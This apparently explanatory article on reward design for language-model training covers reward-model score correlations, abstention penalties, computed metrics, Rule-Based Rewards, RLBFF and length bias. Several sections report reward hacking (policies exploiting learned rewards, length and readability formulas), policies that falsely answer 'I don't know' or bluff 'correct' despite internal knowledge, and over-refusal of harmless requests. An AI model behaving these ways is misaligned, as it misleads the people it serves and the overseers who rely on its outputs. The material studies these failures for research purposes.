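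An unreviewed forum post reports running ArmoRM on 1,600 answers from Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and measuring how similarly each pair of the model's scores ranked them. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text, so its figures need independent confirmation. Honesty and safety had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Safety also correlated at 0.84 with harmlessness and 0.83 with truthfulness, and helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness. The average absolute correlation across all 171 pairs of scores was 0.45.

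A correlation of 0.86 means one ranking accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other (0.86² ≈ 0.74). If developers sampled many such answers and kept those with the highest honesty scores, they would also select for high safety scores almost as strongly. A policy trained on the honesty score alone could therefore get much of its reward by becoming more cautious, without improving its calibration. Setting the safety weight to zero does not prevent this, because much of what raises the safety score also raises the honesty score.

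The correlation may also break down during training. According to the same post, the weight lists wₖ point in nearly unrelated directions, and their overlap explains only 28 per cent of the variation in how strongly the scores correlate. The rest presumably comes from h and from the sample, where answers tended to be good or bad on several dimensions together. A policy trained to raise one score can move to unusual answers where the scores no longer correlate. Developers therefore can't count on safety rising along with the honesty score either.

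Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, offer less direct evidence of overlap. They used ArmoRM to score thousands of language models' answers to 541 instruction-following prompts, and ranked the models once by honesty and once by helpfulness. They then reweighted the questions in other benchmarks to predict each ranking. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the predictions put 77.4 per cent of model pairs in the right order for honesty and 77.8 per cent for helpfulness. The similar accuracy may mean that both rankings largely reflect general ability, but two different rankings can also be equally easy to predict.

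This overlap affects how to interpret experiments that treat the scores as separate goals. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), for example, trains policies on pairs of ArmoRM scores and evaluates them on five, including three not used in training. If one of those three correlates strongly with a score used in training, its improvement is weak evidence that the method generalizes.

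A defender of ArmoRM can reply that the dimensions are correlated in the answers themselves. UltraFeedback's 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and a stronger model will often be more accurate, more helpful and better at recognizing what it doesn't know. On this view, high correlations between the scores are expected, and an honesty score that did not correlate with truthfulness would be a reason for suspicion.

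Distinguishing between the two explanations requires pairs of answers that differ on only one dimension. The forum post built such pairs from HelpSteer2's human ratings, requiring a gap of at least two points on one rating and at most one point on the others. ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer in 95 per cent of 200 pairs, so at least that score measures something close to verbosity. On 200 pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer in 67 per cent and the safety score in 71 per cent, a difference of eight pairs that could easily be chance. HelpSteer2 has no honesty ratings, so the post could not test the honesty score in the same way.

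### Paying for right answers and for "I don't know"

Where the right answer is known, developers can compute a reward for calibration without training a reward model on honesty judgements. They pay +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (answering "I don't know") and −λ for an error, with λ set in advance. If the policy has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

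Abstaining pays 0, so answering pays only when this is positive:

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

At λ = 2, the policy should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. With a 60 per cent chance, answering has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. The threshold is one half at λ = 1 and 91 per cent at λ = 10. At λ = 0, the usual setting in training on problems with checkable answers, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, so policies learn to guess.

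Tone does not affect the reward here. A wrong answer incurs a penalty of λ whether it begins with "certainly" or "perhaps", and the model can avoid the penalty only by answering correctly or abstaining.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the middle value, a reward of 0 for abstaining, matters in GRPO, which compares answers to the same question with each other. Suppose one answer in a group of two is an abstention and the other is wrong. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both get −1, their advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the pair. If abstaining gets 0 instead, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has −1. When the other answer is correct, the rewards are 0 and +1, and the abstention's advantage is −1. This pushes the policy to abstain on questions where its other attempts fail and to answer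 where they succeed.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with λ = 1 and tested it on four question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the model's results on one benchmark, CRAG, where it could consult retrieved documents. The figures are percentages of questions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
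| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The three-valued reward halved the errors compared with the two-valued one, but lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points. Wei and colleagues score each result as the share correct minus the share wrong, which rose from 5.3 before training to 37.2 after. With λ = 1, this score is also the average training reward, so the method has an advantage on it by design. The separate shares of correct and wrong answers are fairer evidence, and they show the same trade-off across the four benchmarks. With retrieval, the three-valued reward averaged 18.8 per cent errors and 44.4 per cent correct answers, against 47.7 and 52.2 per cent for the two-valued reward.

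### How far the penalty controls the policy

If the derivation describes what policies learn, a larger λ should produce more abstentions, and the abandoned answers should be the less reliable ones. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried instructions alone, telling eleven leading models of the time that the penalty for an error was up to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. They then trained small models with different values of λ.

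On logic puzzles, a policy trained with λ = 0 answered nearly every puzzle and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2 per cent, and the policies abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of easy puzzles but 60 to 95 per cent of hard ones. The difference between easy and hard puzzles matters because a policy could also reduce its errors by abstaining at random.

The results on problems from the MATH benchmark allow a rough check of the threshold. The figures are percentages of problems, and those for correct answers and abstentions are partly calculated from the other columns.

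| λ | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the share of questions the policy answered by about 6 points and the share it answered correctly by only 1 point. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the share answered by another 28 points and the share answered correctly by nearly 25, while avoiding 3.5 points of errors. If the policies differ only in when they abstain, the answers dropped in the first step were right about 16 per cent of the time, well below the threshold of 50 per cent. Those dropped in the second step were right about 88 per cent of the time, just below the threshold of 91 per cent. The policies thus behave much as the formula predicts, and under that formula a high penalty makes a policy withhold many correct answers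 for each error it avoids.

The puzzle-solving policy trained with λ = 20 stopped answering. Another, trained with λ = 10, nearly did: it abstained on 97 per cent of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10 per cent by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the drop as the policy learning when to abstain.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, suggest a mechanism for both outcomes. They turn the threshold around to predict the largest penalty that a given policy can bear:

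λ* = p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the policy's accuracy, before training, on the questions it attempts. For a small model that solved 70.1 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems, λ* is about 2.3. Above this value, answering earns less reward on average than abstaining, so training makes the policy answer less often. But correct answers still earn reward, so the policy's accuracy also improves. If it improves enough while the policy still attempts answers, answering again earns more than abstaining. If the policy stops attempting answers before then, it will keep responding "I don't know".

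The measured limit was somewhat higher than 2.3. A run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering, while two runs with a penalty of about 9 collapsed into abstention. The result at the lower penalty comes from a single run, and the threshold also shifts when GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which these experiments did not do. The practical lesson for developers is to measure the policy's accuracy before choosing λ.

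### When a checkable reward teaches false claims

A policy that can solve 70 per cent of problems but answers "I don't know" to nearly all of them is making false claims about what it knows. The reward still encourages this, because an abstention scores 0 whether or not the policy could have solved the problem. The answer key can be used to identify wrong answers, but it has no information about what the policy knows.

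Bottman and Oblomkov treat this as one case of a wider problem, in which a reward pays a sure amount b for a statement that the checker doesn't verify and a larger amount r for a claim that must pass a check. One of their tasks asks whether a short program contains a bug. The policy can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which the checker can confirm, or answer "correct", which earns b without proof. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff. If the policy's counterexamples work with probability p, the honest answer pays more on average only when

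p × r > b

They tested this rule in seven conditions, covering logic problems, two programming models and the abstention task. No run collapsed when p × r exceeded b, but most runs did when p × r was well below b. Rewarding the honest answer too much also caused harm. When p × r was three times b, the two programming models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. The experiments used models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, and many conditions had only one or two runs.

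One of their tests bears on sincerity. Before training, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether a logic problem's conclusion follows from its premises. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten models that had collapsed into always answering that the conclusion follows. Given one random problem with a valid conclusion and one with an invalid conclusion, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The models' internal activity therefore still contained a distinction that their answers no longer showed.

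A rater of answers never sees this kind of evidence, though it falls short of reading the models' beliefs. The probe's scores had shifted, and with its original cutoff it classified 55 to 98 per cent of the problems with invalid conclusions as valid, in line with the models' false answers. Fitting the probe also required problems with known solutions.

Abstention rewards also need known solutions, so they work only for questions with an answer key or a reliable checker. Advice, interpretation and most long answers have neither, and a single "I don't know" can't express doubt about just one claim out of ten. Even when answers can be checked, the reward measures only truth and a coarse form of calibration. A policy would still receive the full +1 if it gave the expected answer while its internal activity indicated a different one.

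## What can a computed metric measure, and where does computation stop?

A computed metric can measure any property that a program can determine from the text or check against a stored reference, such as an answer's length, its language or whether its code passes a set of tests. But many of the qualities people want in an answer have no formula, and the closest property a program can count may be a poor substitute. Some newer methods combine a model's judgment with computation. The model answers short questions about the text, and a simple formula turns its replies into a reward.

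### Four ways to turn a length into a reward

A token counter gives a number n, and developers have to decide what to pay for it. They can pay for length, charge for it, set a limit or set a target:

bonus = n ÷ average length

linear penalty = −a × n

hard budget = 0 if n ≤ B, −1 if n > B

distance from a target = −|n − T| ÷ T

Here, a is the penalty per token, B is the budget and T is the target. The table applies the four formulas to answers of different lengths, with an average of 400 tokens, a = 0.001, B = 400 and T = 300.

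| Length in tokens | Bonus | Linear penalty | Hard budget | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 300 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 1.25 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 600 | 1.50 | −0.60 | −1 | −1.00 |

The linear penalty is lightest for an empty answer, so it makes sense only alongside a reward for content. The budget allows any length below the limit, so it does not encourage the policy to cut an answer from 600 tokens to 500. In GRPO, it also provides no training signal when every answer in a group exceeds the limit. The target penalizes a complete answer of 200 tokens for being too short. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes recipes for reasoning models that use several of these ideas. Some reward a desired length, and others encourage brevity without loss of accuracy.

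The token count is a very good measure of how much computation the model does, because the model does a round of computation for every token. It is a rough measure of reading time and a poor measure of concision, which also depends on the content of the text.

### Format, language, grammar and readability

A format check searches the answer for a required pattern and typically gives a reward of 1 if the pattern is there and 0 or −1 if it isn't. DeepSeek used one to train its reasoning models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The policy had to put its reasoning between two tags, which makes the reasoning easy to separate from the answer and inspect. The tags don't guarantee that the text between them makes sense. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, models with a well-designed prompt can learn the format quickly from accuracy rewards alone, and a separate format reward may encourage reward hacking.

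DeepSeek also computed a reward for keeping to one language, because an early model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning:

language consistency = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The reward slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning that they can read.

Lai and colleagues considered three software tools for their translation task, including Lingua and LanguageTool. Lingua uses statistics on short sequences of characters to estimate how likely a text is to be in a given language. Those statistics come from training on text, so even a fixed procedure can contain a learned component. LanguageTool looks for grammar errors word by word. A fluent, grammatical English sentence can score high on Lingua and show no errors in LanguageTool even if it mistranslates the Spanish original.

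The third tool, Textstat, calculates readability. One of its formulas is the Flesch reading ease score, in which a higher number means easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

"The cat sat on the mat" has six words of one syllable each, so its Flesch reading-ease score is 206.835 − 6.09 − 84.6 = 116.1. "Mat the on sat cat the" gets the same score. The formula uses word and sentence length to estimate ease of reading because easy texts usually have short words and sentences, but a policy can shorten both without making a text any clearer.

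### Constraints, reference answers and tests

Some prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as "use the word *harbour* exactly three times". The reward from a constraint checker can be the share of instructions that the answer follows, or it can be given only if the answer follows them all. Policies don't necessarily learn to follow such instructions from rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only with rewards for accuracy and format. On IF-Eval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, R1-Zero followed every instruction in 46.6 per cent of prompts. DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on example answers and with rewards from learned models, did so in 83.3 per cent.

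An exact-match reward is 1 if the final answer equals a stored reference and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a box so that a program could find it. The comparison can miss correct answers in an unexpected form. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "180 minutes" where the reference is "3 hours", and 90° where it is 0.5π. Software that converts expressions to a common form catches some of these cases. The comparison also checks only the final answer, so a policy that reaches it by faulty reasoning still gets the full reward.

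For code, a program runs the answer on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so the reward is only as reliable as the tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests were not public and had a language model write programs that generated candidate tests. The team discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then selected those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. Running the tests requires only computation, but which errors they can catch depends partly on the programs the language model wrote.

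### Two answers of 32 words

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale, and the policy writes two answers.

Bread goes stale mainly because its starch slowly recrystallizes after baking, which firms the crumb. Refrigeration speeds this up, so bread keeps better at room temperature or in the freezer. Reheating softens it temporarily.

This answer is padded: "That is a great question, and one that many people ask. There are several things to consider, but essentially bread goes stale because its starch changes over time after it is baked."

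Each answer has exactly 32 words. With words in place of tokens, all four length formulas give them the same reward, whatever the price, budget or target. The first answer explains the cause, warns against the refrigerator, and tells the reader how to store bread and how to revive it. The second gives a vaguer version of the cause. A reader would call the first one concise, meaning something like

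concision = useful content ÷ length

A counter measures the length of a response exactly. If that length is used as a score for useful content, the score isn't valid, because it doesn't measure how much useful content the response has.

A lower word limit doesn't solve the problem. Under a linear length penalty, deleting "Reheating briefly softens it" raises the reward as much as deleting any four words of padding. A program that looks for repeated phrases would miss the padding because neither answer repeats itself. Developers could ban "great question", but the policy could then learn to use other padding. To tell the two answers apart, they need an estimate of useful content, such as the score from a completeness model.

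### How the two kinds compare

| | Learned aspect reward | Computed metric |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Often thousands of judgements | No judgements, but some checks need a reference answer or tests for each prompt |
| Running cost | A pass through a model for every answer | Tiny for a count, high for tests of large software |
| Repeatability | Stable for a fixed model, except when it samples a written judgement | Normally the same score every time with the same version of the tool |
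| Auditability | Developers can test the scores but can't read off the reasons | Anyone can read the procedure |
| Coverage | Any quality that raters can recognize | Only properties with a known procedure |
| Typical failure | Rewards something that often accompanies quality, such as a confident tone | Rewards the literal property without its purpose, or rejects a valid answer in an unexpected form |

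Computing a metric can take longer than running a learned reward model. The single-score reward models in Wang and colleagues' tests took less than a tenth of a second per item. DeepSeek, by contrast, had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because checking the answers took too long.

Readers can quickly find mistakes in a computed metric by checking its formula. In the ALARM paper, for example, Lai and colleagues define the grammar error rate as the token count divided by the number of errors. That figure would rise as the grammar improved, yet they treat a lower rate as better and report averages of about 1.2 per cent. They presumably divided errors by tokens. A reversed preference in a learned reward model can be harder to find because the model has billions of parameters and no such formula to check.

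Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of precision and recall. Reward models trained on human feedback have low precision because they give high scores to some answers that don't deserve them. Answer checkers have low recall because they reject some good answers, a description that fits exact matching. A token count used to reward concision also has low precision, since it gives a padded answer the same score as a dense one of the same length.

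### DeepSeek's case for rules, and its return to learned rewards

The best-known case for computed rewards appears in *DeepSeek-R1*, first published in January 2025. The team used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for final answers or for individual steps, because it had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already recommended using rules wherever possible, on the grounds that they resist manipulation.

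During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This shows that a rule-based reward can support long training, but not how much worse a neural reward model would have done on the same problems.

Models can exploit fixed formulas too. Years before R1, researchers trained translation and summarization systems on BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that these systems learned to write clumsy text that scored well, and that metrics that compare meaning, which often rely on learned models, greatly reduced the problem. Matching a mathematics answer is hard to exploit because a correct result is nearly what the developers want, whereas shared phrases are a much weaker sign of a good translation.

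The case for learned rewards rests on qualities that people can recognize and use to compare answers, but that nobody has a formula for, such as coherence, tactful tone, or an explanation pitched at the right level. DeepSeek writes that a dependable reward is difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and it used learned rewards for general prompts when training DeepSeek-R1. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs, chosen so that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

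DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Over that stage, the score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges responses to general requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The ArenaHard figure probably overstates the benefit of the learned reward a little, because the helpfulness model was trained on judgements that another DeepSeek model made with a prompt in ArenaHard's format.

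DeepSeek's researchers have since worked on better learned rewards with DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own criteria for a prompt and grades the answers against them. Others have extended rule-based rewards to new tasks. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, lists Logic-RL, which combines accuracy and format rewards for logic problems, and Visual-RFT, which rewards a vision model for how closely the box it draws around an object overlaps with the correct one. Many developers use both kinds of reward, and Wang and colleagues name several open models trained on both human feedback and checkable answers.

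### Rule-Based Rewards: a model checks short propositions

A rule such as "refusals should not be judgemental" is hard to program, so OpenAI had a language model check it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticizes the user's request". They had observed that language models answer specific questions more accurately than they apply a long policy. DeepMind's earlier Sparrow also used written rules, but, as *AutoRule* (2025) explains, it trained a reward model on human raters' labels of violations.

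For each proposition, a grader model reads the prompt and the answer and gives a probability of "yes". The total reward adds these probabilities, each with its own weight, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a probability from the grader. Some of the terms combine several propositions into a class, such as "ideal refusal". To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, whose correct ranking followed from the rules. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights to minimize

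loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better answer)

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a judgemental refusal 1.4 and a polite one 1.0. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. Now suppose the grader puts the probability of judgemental language at 0.9 for the first refusal and 0.05 for the second. Giving that probability a weight of −2 changes the total scores to −0.4 and 0.9. The polite refusal now leads by 1.3, so the loss is zero.

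Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the grader's instructions, but the grader has to be large. Averaged over the propositions, the four sizes they tested were right 43.8, 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the time, so the smallest did worse than random guessing. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests.

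The main experiment compared policies trained on helpfulness data alone, on helpfulness data plus human safety comparisons, and on helpfulness data plus the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which policy had written them.

| Training | Safe answers (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
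| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is twice the product of the two percentages divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. The rules beat the human data by 5.4 points but training on helpfulness alone by only 1.3, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The benefit over helpfulness training is clearer on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. On those prompts, the rules raised the share of safe answers from 85.7 to 95.2 per cent, according to Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier.

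A gap in the human data helps explain its result. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a needless refusal, and the first policy trained on the data refused every harmless request in the test. The team added more such examples before running the comparison in the table. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with Rule-Based Rewards, because the grader penalizes a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

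Mu and colleagues expect more trouble with subjective tasks. A grader can check that an essay avoids slang, but they would use human comparisons to judge its overall coherence. The written propositions make the reward easier to audit than an ordinary reward model, though a wrong "yes" from the grader is as hard to explain as any other model error.

### RLBFF: yes or no on any principle

Rule-Based Rewards use a short list of propositions for one domain, while *RLBFF* uses more than a thousand principles drawn from people's written comments on answers. Wang and colleagues started with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three comments on each answer. A language model extracted principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information" from every comment and recorded whether the answer satisfied each one. It also had to cite the words in the comment that supported its verdict.

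The team then dropped principles that an answer met only partly, and kept only those for which every annotator had written something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9 per cent of cases.

The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is

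reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the reward model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 1.39. If the probabilities are equal, the reward is 0. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a natural zero point, and developers can change what it measures by changing the principle. The table compares the model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. JudgeBench and RM-Bench mostly test correctness, while PrincipleBench, which the team built from human labels, tests whether a model can identify which of two answers satisfies a stated principle.

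| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | PrincipleBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes or no on a principle | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes or no, after written reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Part of the gain on the first two benchmarks comes from extra information. The team gave the model the principle that best suited each category of question, while the Bradley-Terry model received none. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. The choice of principle accounts for about a third of the lead on RM-Bench and nearly three quarters of it on JudgeBench.

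PrincipleBench comes closer to testing whether a score measures the dimension it is meant to measure. It has 487 pairs, so the lead of 2.1 points is about ten pairs. Judging by the percentages for single principles, the new model got two more pairs right out of 32 on clarity, four more out of 39 on repetition, and two fewer out of 94 on accuracy. The Bradley-Terry model was right on 89.5 per cent of pairs without being told the principle, which suggests that the answer that satisfied the principle was usually better overall. A harder test would use pairs in which the answer that is better overall fails on the principle.

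The version that reasons in writing did best on correctness and worst on the principles. The researchers suspect it inherited a focus on correctness from the reasoning model they started with. They still used it to train Qwen3-32B, an open chat model, whose score on the second version of ArenaHard rose from 44.0 to 55.6.

### Which rules in a rubric deserve trust

Some developers now train their main models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Gehrmann notes that Google describes rubric-based scoring, alongside learned reward models, as instrumental in training Gemini 2.5. Some criteria are less reliable than others, and in *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify the weak ones without further training.

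They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they calculated how often the answer that people preferred had the higher rating. They also calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93, so rules with widely spread ratings predicted people's choices less well. Their method gives each rule k a weight that shrinks as its entropy H grows:

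weight ∝ e^(−Hₖ ÷ 2)

Li and colleagues report that giving less weight to rules with higher-entropy ratings beat equal weights, random weights and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the safety part of RewardBench. Their explanation is that evenly spread ratings resemble guessing. But a perfect rule could also spread its ratings evenly if the answers varied that much in quality. A rule that gives every answer the same rating can't distinguish between them, yet it has zero entropy, so the formula would give it more than twice the weight of a rule with ratings spread over five levels. The correlation between entropy and accuracy is strong for these ten rules, but it may not hold for a rubric with a criterion that nearly every answer meets. Accuracy here also means agreement with overall preference, so a rule can lose weight even if it measures its own dimension well.

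More detailed criteria may also help the grader. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, written guidelines brought a model's grades significantly closer to human annotators' grades. But Gehrmann cites two earlier studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to such graders, so developers should test a rubric against human grades before using it to assign rewards.

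### Metrics and reward models as one problem

Researchers who evaluate translations and summaries have spent decades on such tests. Gehrmann argues that they and reward model developers face the same task, since both score generated text and want the scores to agree with human judgement. He uses "metric" for any automatic evaluation measure, including models trained on human ratings. In his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 per cent of citations crossed from one field to the other.

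Two small experiments suggest how the separation affects performance. In the first, CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, judged difficult pairs from a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation in 86 per cent of pairs, against 80 for the far larger GPT-4o, but the better Chinese-to-English translation in only 59 per cent, against 77. The second experiment tested judgements of whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained for this purpose had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while the best general language model reached 0.50. The metric had the advantage of training on similar data, but any reward model built for that one aspect would have the same advantage.

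Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods for collecting judgements, finding spurious correlations and checking whether scores are calibrated, but he doesn't want them to merge. His reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If developers reward a policy for passing LanguageTool's grammar check, its error count there will probably fall whether or not its writing improves. They need a different tool, or human readers, to check whether the writing has improved.

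## Why do learned rewards track length, and can a token count correct them?

Learned rewards track length because preferred answers in the training data are often longer, and because length is easier for a reward model to detect than most of the qualities people care about. Subtracting a multiple of the token count from the reward can shorten a policy's answers. But the penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding, and some recent reward models already give correct answers lower scores for being long.

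### How comparisons teach length

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the average length of answers in three public sets of comparisons. Preferred answers were longer than rejected ones in all three. They averaged 1,055 tokens against 624 in Arena Human Preference, 439 against 373 in HelpSteer3, and 79 against 73 in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Longer answers partly deserve their higher rewards, because covering more of the question usually takes more words. But in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) also attribute the higher rewards to human raters, who favour longer answers disproportionately. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both reasons for preferring a longer answer alike, because it depends only on which answer won, not why.

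Suppose a reward model can detect nothing about two answers except which is longer, and the longer one wins 55.7 per cent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores higher by

log(0.557 ÷ 0.443) = 0.229

If a reward model has learned only a small bonus for length, its scores track length perfectly. The correlation weakens only as the model learns to detect other qualities. If those qualities are hard to learn, even a slight length imbalance in the data can therefore produce a strong correlation. Recognizing a false claim, for example, is harder than detecting length because it requires knowledge of the subject.

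*Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on this effect, plots the scores that a reward model trained on Anthropic's data gave to 4,000 answers, and the scores rise strongly with length.

### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the benefit of training on a learned reward came from longer answers. They used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. WebGPT contains general questions, with human comparisons of long answers. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which the prompts that produced the answers also determined the preference labels.

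To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group, estimates the gain in reward at equal length.

They also trained policies on length alone. The only reward was the previous section's distance-from-target metric plus 1. As a simpler baseline, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model.

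| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| The same, with a stronger drift penalty (%) | 15.1 | 56.5 | 19.1 |
| Win rate, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate, length-only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
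| Win rate, longest of eight (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

On WebGPT, only 2.0 per cent of the reward gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15.1 per cent. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so the policy could gain less reward by writing more.

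The length-only reward matched the learned reward to within two points in every setting. Even if the simulated annotators favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. Without that penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53 and 51 per cent.

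### Seven attempts to break the link

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth in length. Four of their changes affected PPO. They tripled the drift penalty, rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, left answers above a length limit out of the updates, or added a linear length term:

adjusted reward = score + (1 − n ÷ N) × s

Here N is a maximum length and s is the running standard deviation of the rewards, so each extra token costs s ÷ N.

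The other three changes affected the reward model's training data. Balancing meant removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often for each size of length difference. Augmentation added pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different prompt. Truncation kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the total. Each table cell gives the average length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard PPO.

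| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230; 50% | 257; 50% | 94; 50% |
| Stronger drift penalty | 120; 45% | 250; 45% | 97; 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128; 49% | 249; 46% | 82; 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127; 48% | failed | failed |
| Linear length term | failed | failed | 72; 44% |
| Balanced data | no result | 148; 57% | 82; 44% |
| Augmented data | 139; 49% | 256; 58% | 112; 44% |
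| Truncated data | 141; 44% | 244; 44% | 97; 50% |

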